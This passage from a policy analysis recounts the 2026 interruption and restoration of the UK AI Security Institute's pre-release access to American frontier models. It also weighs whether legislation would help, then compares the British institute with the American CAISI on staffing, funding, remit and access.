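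The senior official justified the request by saying that American systems had to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, so a government might sensibly want to repair its own systems before others can use the model. The official also told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The claim to go first was not new, since governments at Bletchley in 2023 had recognised a role in testing models developed in their own countries.

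Keeping the models from a close ally's testers seems unlikely to make American systems much safer. The Institute has generally tested models without asking for their weights, so it would not have a copy to steal. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he was right, a few British researchers with temporary access were not the main weakness.

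The published accounts also differ on which models were affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models launched on 22 September and wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Stan's summary of Politico's report names only one model that Anthropic had held back, Mythos 5.1.

| Company | Models | What it reportedly did | What it said publicly |
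|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Withheld it from the Institute | Access limited to American organisations at first; no comment on the request |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Withheld it, according to Kelly | No comment reported |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unclear; Kelly reported that the request covered them | No comment on the request |
| Google DeepMind | None named | Not named in reports of the request, but later listed among the companies free to share models again | No statement reported |

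Mythos 5.1 was probably the most serious loss. The Institute can test a model on general sale as any customer would, though too late to warn anyone before the launch. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only through "trusted access" programmes, at first to American organisations, so the Institute had no ordinary way to study a model built for hacking and biology, two of the fields that worry it most.

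It is also uncertain whether the White House caused Anthropic's decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that an American order in September had prompted the company to restrict the model. That is plausible, because Anthropic was already coordinating with the government at the launch, and the official described a policy that applied to every new model. But the press reported the missing model 15 days before it reported the White House's request, and no public account gives the date of the first request.

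Butcher's word "order" may also be too strong, since Politico and Reuters both described a request. The difference may have been small in practice, because the government had banned exports of Anthropic's models a few months earlier and the company knew that officials could turn a request into an instruction.

### Access restored

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's account of the story, the Institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Kanishka Narayan lobbied privately. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described the change as a sign that the administration was softening its stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security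 incidents involving their models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the reversal.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Anthropic, which released Mythos 5.1 in the week before 9 September. By the time The Telegraph published its story, the company had kept at least one model from the Institute for about five weeks. It is unclear whether the Institute tested Mythos 5.1 after that.

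The terms of the reversal are also unclear. If the US government gave up its claim to review models first, the Institute got back what it had before. But the US could still go first while letting companies share models with the Institute before release. If it only agreed to finish its review sooner, the Institute's testing time now depends on how quickly American officials work, and a long review could leave very little.

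Narayan's part in this is some evidence that the Institute's new place in government was useful. He attended cabinet, knew the Institute well, had few other responsibilities and could raise a problem with Washington as a minister. Burnham had also met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, though it is not known whether they discussed the models. But the account of Narayan's lobbying comes from a single newspaper, and British officials had reason to give their minister the credit. The White House may have changed its mind for reasons unrelated to the lobbying.

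The two governments still disagreed on regulation after the reversal. Trump had argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves, while Narayan was due to argue in London, the day after The Telegraph's report, that the companies could not be left to do so.

### Would a law have helped?

The interruption strengthened the case for a legal right to test models. The lack of such a right was one of the gaps Byrne's committee identified in November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the Institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

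A law could also deal with secrecy by requiring a company to disclose whether the Institute had tested a model before its release in Britain, and if not, why not. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, and the government's statement did not mention the model. Requiring disclosure would be a much smaller step than giving the Institute power to demand models or block them, but it would still tell MPs which companies have refused, something they have been asking since the spring of 2024.

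Another argument for compulsion is that a duty on every large developer would stop companies from getting ahead of rivals by skipping the tests, at least for models sold in Britain.

One objection is that compulsion could make cooperation shallower. Parliament can require a company to provide a model, but would find it much harder to define in law the help that made the 2025 safeguards tests useful, such as unpublished tools, explanations from engineers and frank discussion of what had failed. Google DeepMind has also promised to share "ideas", which no law could compel. A company facing penalties might send everything through its lawyers and provide only what the law required. The Institute would then have access to every model but understand each one less well.

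This objection has some force, but it assumes that a company's goodwill would disappear once it had a legal duty. Banks talk informally to supervisors who can also punish them, and a company would still want the Institute's findings. A law could set a minimum and leave everything above it voluntary. The greater danger may be to the Institute's position. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Engineers might be less candid with testers who could use their answers to stop a launch, so Parliament might do better to give any enforcement powers to a different body.

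American control of the companies is a more serious difficulty. Britain's main leverage over foreign developers is access to its market, and a law could make testing a condition of selling a model there. Such a law might have covered Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. It would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was offering that model only to organisations in the United States. To cover it, Parliament would have had to regulate a model that a Californian company had built and offered only in its own country.

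Even for models on sale in Britain, a company could face contradictory demands from London and Washington. If the White House had only made a request, a British legal duty might have given the company a respectable reason to refuse. If Washington had issued a binding order, most American companies would surely have obeyed it and delayed their British launch. British businesses would then have gone without the model, and the Institute would still not have tested it.

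Britain has some other leverage, since Google DeepMind is based in London and OpenAI planned to enlarge its office there. But the 2025 memoranda were largely an attempt to attract that sort of investment, and ministers would be reluctant to threaten it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed making the Institute less dependent on early access. They noted that other public bodies and American non-profits increasingly compete with it as testers, and suggested that it work on problems where it has an advantage. These include identifying AI agents and tracing what they do, and verification, which would let one party check another's claims about its AI systems. They thought the Institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. This would give the Institute useful work if its access were interrupted again, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased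 American model can do.

An agreement with the American government would address what went wrong in September more directly. It could limit how long American officials have sole access to a model and guarantee British testers a minimum period of access before release. Narayan may have obtained something like this in October, but neither government appears to have published any terms, and an informal promise from the White House would be as easy to withdraw as one from a company.

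## The American institute over the same period

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain. The president changed fourteen months later, and the American institute, like the British one, kept working under a new name. By late 2026 it was still testing the companies' models, but it had no permanent director and far less money than the British one, and the White House was playing a growing part in running it.

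### What Trump inherited

Joe Biden's administration created the American institute to carry out his 2023 executive order on AI and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that researches measurement and helps industry agree on technical standards. The institute was a small addition to NIST, which dates from 1901 and has about 3,400 employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*.

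Congress had never passed a law to establish the American institute. According to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the department could therefore change its purpose or abolish it by a simple administrative decision. A British minister could do much the same to the UK Institute.

The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she was a special assistant to the president for economic policy (NIST, 2024). She had also helped to write the executive order, according to *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (Whitford, 2025). The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety (NIST, 2024). He had sat on the British Taskforce's first advisory board.

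The institute had very little money. It got $10 million for the 2024 financial year, while NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 per cent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). That July the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying, announced a loan of another $10 million, spread over two years, from a fund for modernising government technology (GSA, 2024).

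IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal* put the British institute's initial funding at more than ten times the American institute's. But the British money covered two years, so the annual ratio was probably closer to six to one.

The American institute got better written agreements than the British one. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how it would get major new models "prior to and following their public release". None of the three memoranda that Britain signed in 2025 was as clear about timing. The American ones were not legally binding either (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The two institutes planned to give the companies feedback together,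 and their joint tests followed in autumn 2024.

### The first months under Trump

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and soon revoked Biden's executive order. Kelly left on 5 February, and it is unclear whether anyone had asked her to go. In a post reported by Dastin for Reuters, she said she was confident the institute's future was "bright".

NIST's leadership was also changing. Its acting director, Craig Burkhardt, had arrived in January as deputy director, a White House appointment according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*. Axios (2025) reported in February that Trump had not nominated anyone for the permanent job. By June, at least six other senior officials were also in acting roles, according to a staff presentation by NIST (2025). In Britain, by contrast, DSIT's permanent secretary had stayed in her job when Labour took office.

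On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported planned layoffs at NIST. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) noted that revoking Biden's order had not abolished the institute, but concluded that it now seemed "effectively done for anyway". That was a reasonable guess at the time, but it was wrong. It is unclear how many of the institute's own staff lost their jobs that spring.

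In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that renamed the institute but left its responsibilities largely unchanged. It also noted that the institute had been absent from the Paris AI summit that February. Within days, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name that omitted "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

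Lutnick claimed that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports. Peter Kyle had been much politer about the past when he renamed the British Institute four months earlier. But Lutnick kept the testing. His department said CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government for tests and joint research, and would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, according to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit.

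MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for the institute's funding and had good reason to describe the change positively. Later events mostly support his view as far as testing is concerned, though the institute's remit narrowed.

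NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the body's official page under its latest name, limits the centre's tests to "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It devotes much of its space to foreign models and competition with other countries, and tells the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It does not mention alignment or loss of control, on which the British Institute was doing more and more work. But the list of risks is open-ended, and Christiano, an alignment researcher, was still head of AI safety in July 2026.

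### What continued

The centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under Biden and tested a model from each before he left office, so Trump's officials continued work already under way. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* wrongly says the centre began working with such companies early in Trump's presidency. It is unclear whether the 2024 agreements remain in force in their original form.

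The centre also made testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website that May without explanation. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing new models as it always had.

Its other work looks much like what a standards agency would do under any president. According to NIST, in 2026 the centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and arranged to help the government test AI systems before buying them. The institute's consortium of outside organisations also survived. NIST renamed it in May 2026 and gave it six task groups, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

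The United States also remained in the international network of such institutes, although it had missed some of the joint tests. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed it among the ten members.

There seems to be no official headcount for the American institute. Transformer put the British Institute's staff at more than three times the American total, which would mean fewer than about 70 American staff if the British had 200. Mara Campbell was acting chief operating officer and chief of staff in 2024, and by March 2026 Andrew Kane was chief of staff (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), a page for a research scientist, dates from that June, which suggests that the centre was still adding people.

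### The disruption of 2026

The centre had more trouble in Trump's second year than in his first. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, but removed him within days. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

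Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, the day Andy Burnham became prime minister in Britain. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In April, however, the department had called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Mitchell's report of that statement mentions no time limit. CyberScoop could not get further details about why he left.

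Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took over as acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still had not done so in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Meanwhile, the centre had little say in bigger decisions. Transformer found that CAISI had apparently done its own tests days before the June ban on exporting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that Fall had received a briefing on what the models could do. But the decision came out of a struggle between White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results seem to have had little influence on it, even though CAISI was part of the department that formally imposed the ban.

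That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. A less reliable account, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), attributes the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. His office later asked American companies to hold new models back from the British. According to the same account, CAISI had already published more than 40 evaluations.

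The ban was not complete. The centre's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July. Officials may therefore have been more concerned about results on American models than on Chinese ones. By early December NIST was also asking for public comments on the centre's draft guidance on uplift studies, a type of study the British Institute had been running since at least 2024. ABC News had reported a month earlier that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that report was either too sweeping or already going out of date.

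In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

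By then the body had its third name. Trump had decided at the end of September that the government would call AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. The renaming barely changed the centre's official duties, and several repeat those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

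### The two bodies side by side

The British column starts with the July 2024 election and the American column with Trump's return to office in January 2025. Both run to early December 2026.

| Measure | British Institute | American institute, later CAISI and CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Director and chief technology officer stayed through the election; three directors between August 2025 and August 2026; several leaders from Sunak's time in charge in late 2026 | Founding director left after 16 days; two directors came and went in 2026; only an acting head since July 2026; head of AI safety stayed until at least July 2026 |
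| Programmes | Testing, free software and grants continued; work on alignment and crime grew | Testing, guidance and joint work with Britain continued; officials restricted publication from June 2026 |
| Money | £66 million in 2025–26; £60 million a year planned to 2030, with £120 million added in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
| Remit | Bias excluded; loss of control and effects on society kept | Narrowed towards national security and foreign models; "safety" dropped |
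| Access to models | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 and restored in October | Voluntary; agreements with at least five developers; American testers saw Mythos 5.1 when the Institute did not |
| Place in government | Moved as a whole from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 | Still part of NIST, but with growing White House control |

The British institute is ahead on people, money and breadth of work, and the American one on access. Both moved closer to the head of government within a few months of each other. The British move was formal and complete, while the American one was partly informal, involved only some of the staff, and left it unclear who was in charge.

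Comparing the two bodies may make the Americans look weaker than they are. The American centre's job is to lead *unclassified* tests, and other parts of the government, including the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, have their own expertise. Transformer noted that the companies' published safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none. This is good evidence that the Institute was doing useful work, but weaker evidence about the Americans, because their findings may have stayed inside the government.

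### What two cases can show

The obvious explanation for the difference is that British officials stay when the government changes, while American appointees leave. The two founding directors are the closest comparison, since both came from the office of the leader who created their institute. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, stayed under Labour, while Kelly left just over two weeks after the administration changed.

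But Ilott's new ministers had promised to keep the Institute, while Kelly's new president had just revoked an order she had helped to write, so she might not have wanted to stay even with a permanent contract. Henry de Zoete had a civil service job and still left within weeks of the British election. The rules on political appointments also do not explain why Christiano, whom Biden's commerce secretary had chosen, was still at the American institute eighteen months into Trump's term.

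Money is another possible cause, since a body with $10 million has fewer managers to keep it running when a director leaves. But the funding gap long predates Trump's return and has not changed much under him. In 2026 Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American level, and ABC News put it at about eight times. The figures differ mainly because Transformer counted half of the loan, giving the centre $15 million. The annual gap under Sunak and Biden was also roughly six to one.

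His administration even asked Congress for more money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reported that the White House wanted $27 million for the centre in the 2027 financial year. It estimated that even a minimal version of the work in Trump's own AI plan would cost $26 million a year, and the full version $84 million. The administration had given the centre more work than it could afford to do, but was not trying to close it.

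The third difference is how far each new government disagreed with the last one. Labour broadly agreed with Sunak about the Institute, so the 2024 election did not severely test whether it could survive hostile ministers. The American institute's survival is more impressive in this respect, because Trump rejected Biden's approach to AI.

Even so, Republican opinion was mixed. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, argued that the centre had the right focus and needed more capacity. FedScoop reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had proposed raising its funding to $100 million but withdrew the proposal, and that Zoe Lofgren, a leading Democrat on his committee, would have voted for it. A bill before Congress in July 2026 would have written the centre's role into law. The party seems to have objected more to Biden's order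 and the word "safety" than to testing models.

The US government can also put pressure on developers based in its own country in ways that the British government cannot, which helps its testers get access to models even when they have little money or influence. But being in the same country as the developers exposes the testers to the government's quarrels with those companies. Burns appears to have lost his job because he had worked for Anthropic, whereas the British hired Jade Leung partly because of her years at OpenAI.

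Britain had permanent officials, more money, a friendly successor government and mostly foreign companies, and the United States had the reverse of each. Any one of these four differences, or a combination of them, could account for much of the contrast in the table. Because the four occur together, separating their effects would require other cases, such as a well-funded American institute under a hostile president or a British government elected on a promise to undo its predecessor's AI policy, and neither has existed yet.

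The timing also makes it harder to blame the American centre's troubles mainly on the change of president, since most of them should then have come in 2025. Kelly's departure, the threatened layoffs and the first renaming came that year, but the removal of Burns, the limits on publishing and the White House's growing control all came at least fifteen months after the inauguration. By then new models had become much better at hacking and senior politicians had started to take notice, so some of the troubles may have come from AI becoming important rather than from the change of government.

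The two cases are also not independent. The US government may have influenced both the British Institute's change of name and its loss of access in September 2026. Part of what happened to the Institute may therefore have resulted from the American change of president, which makes Britain a poor control for the American case.
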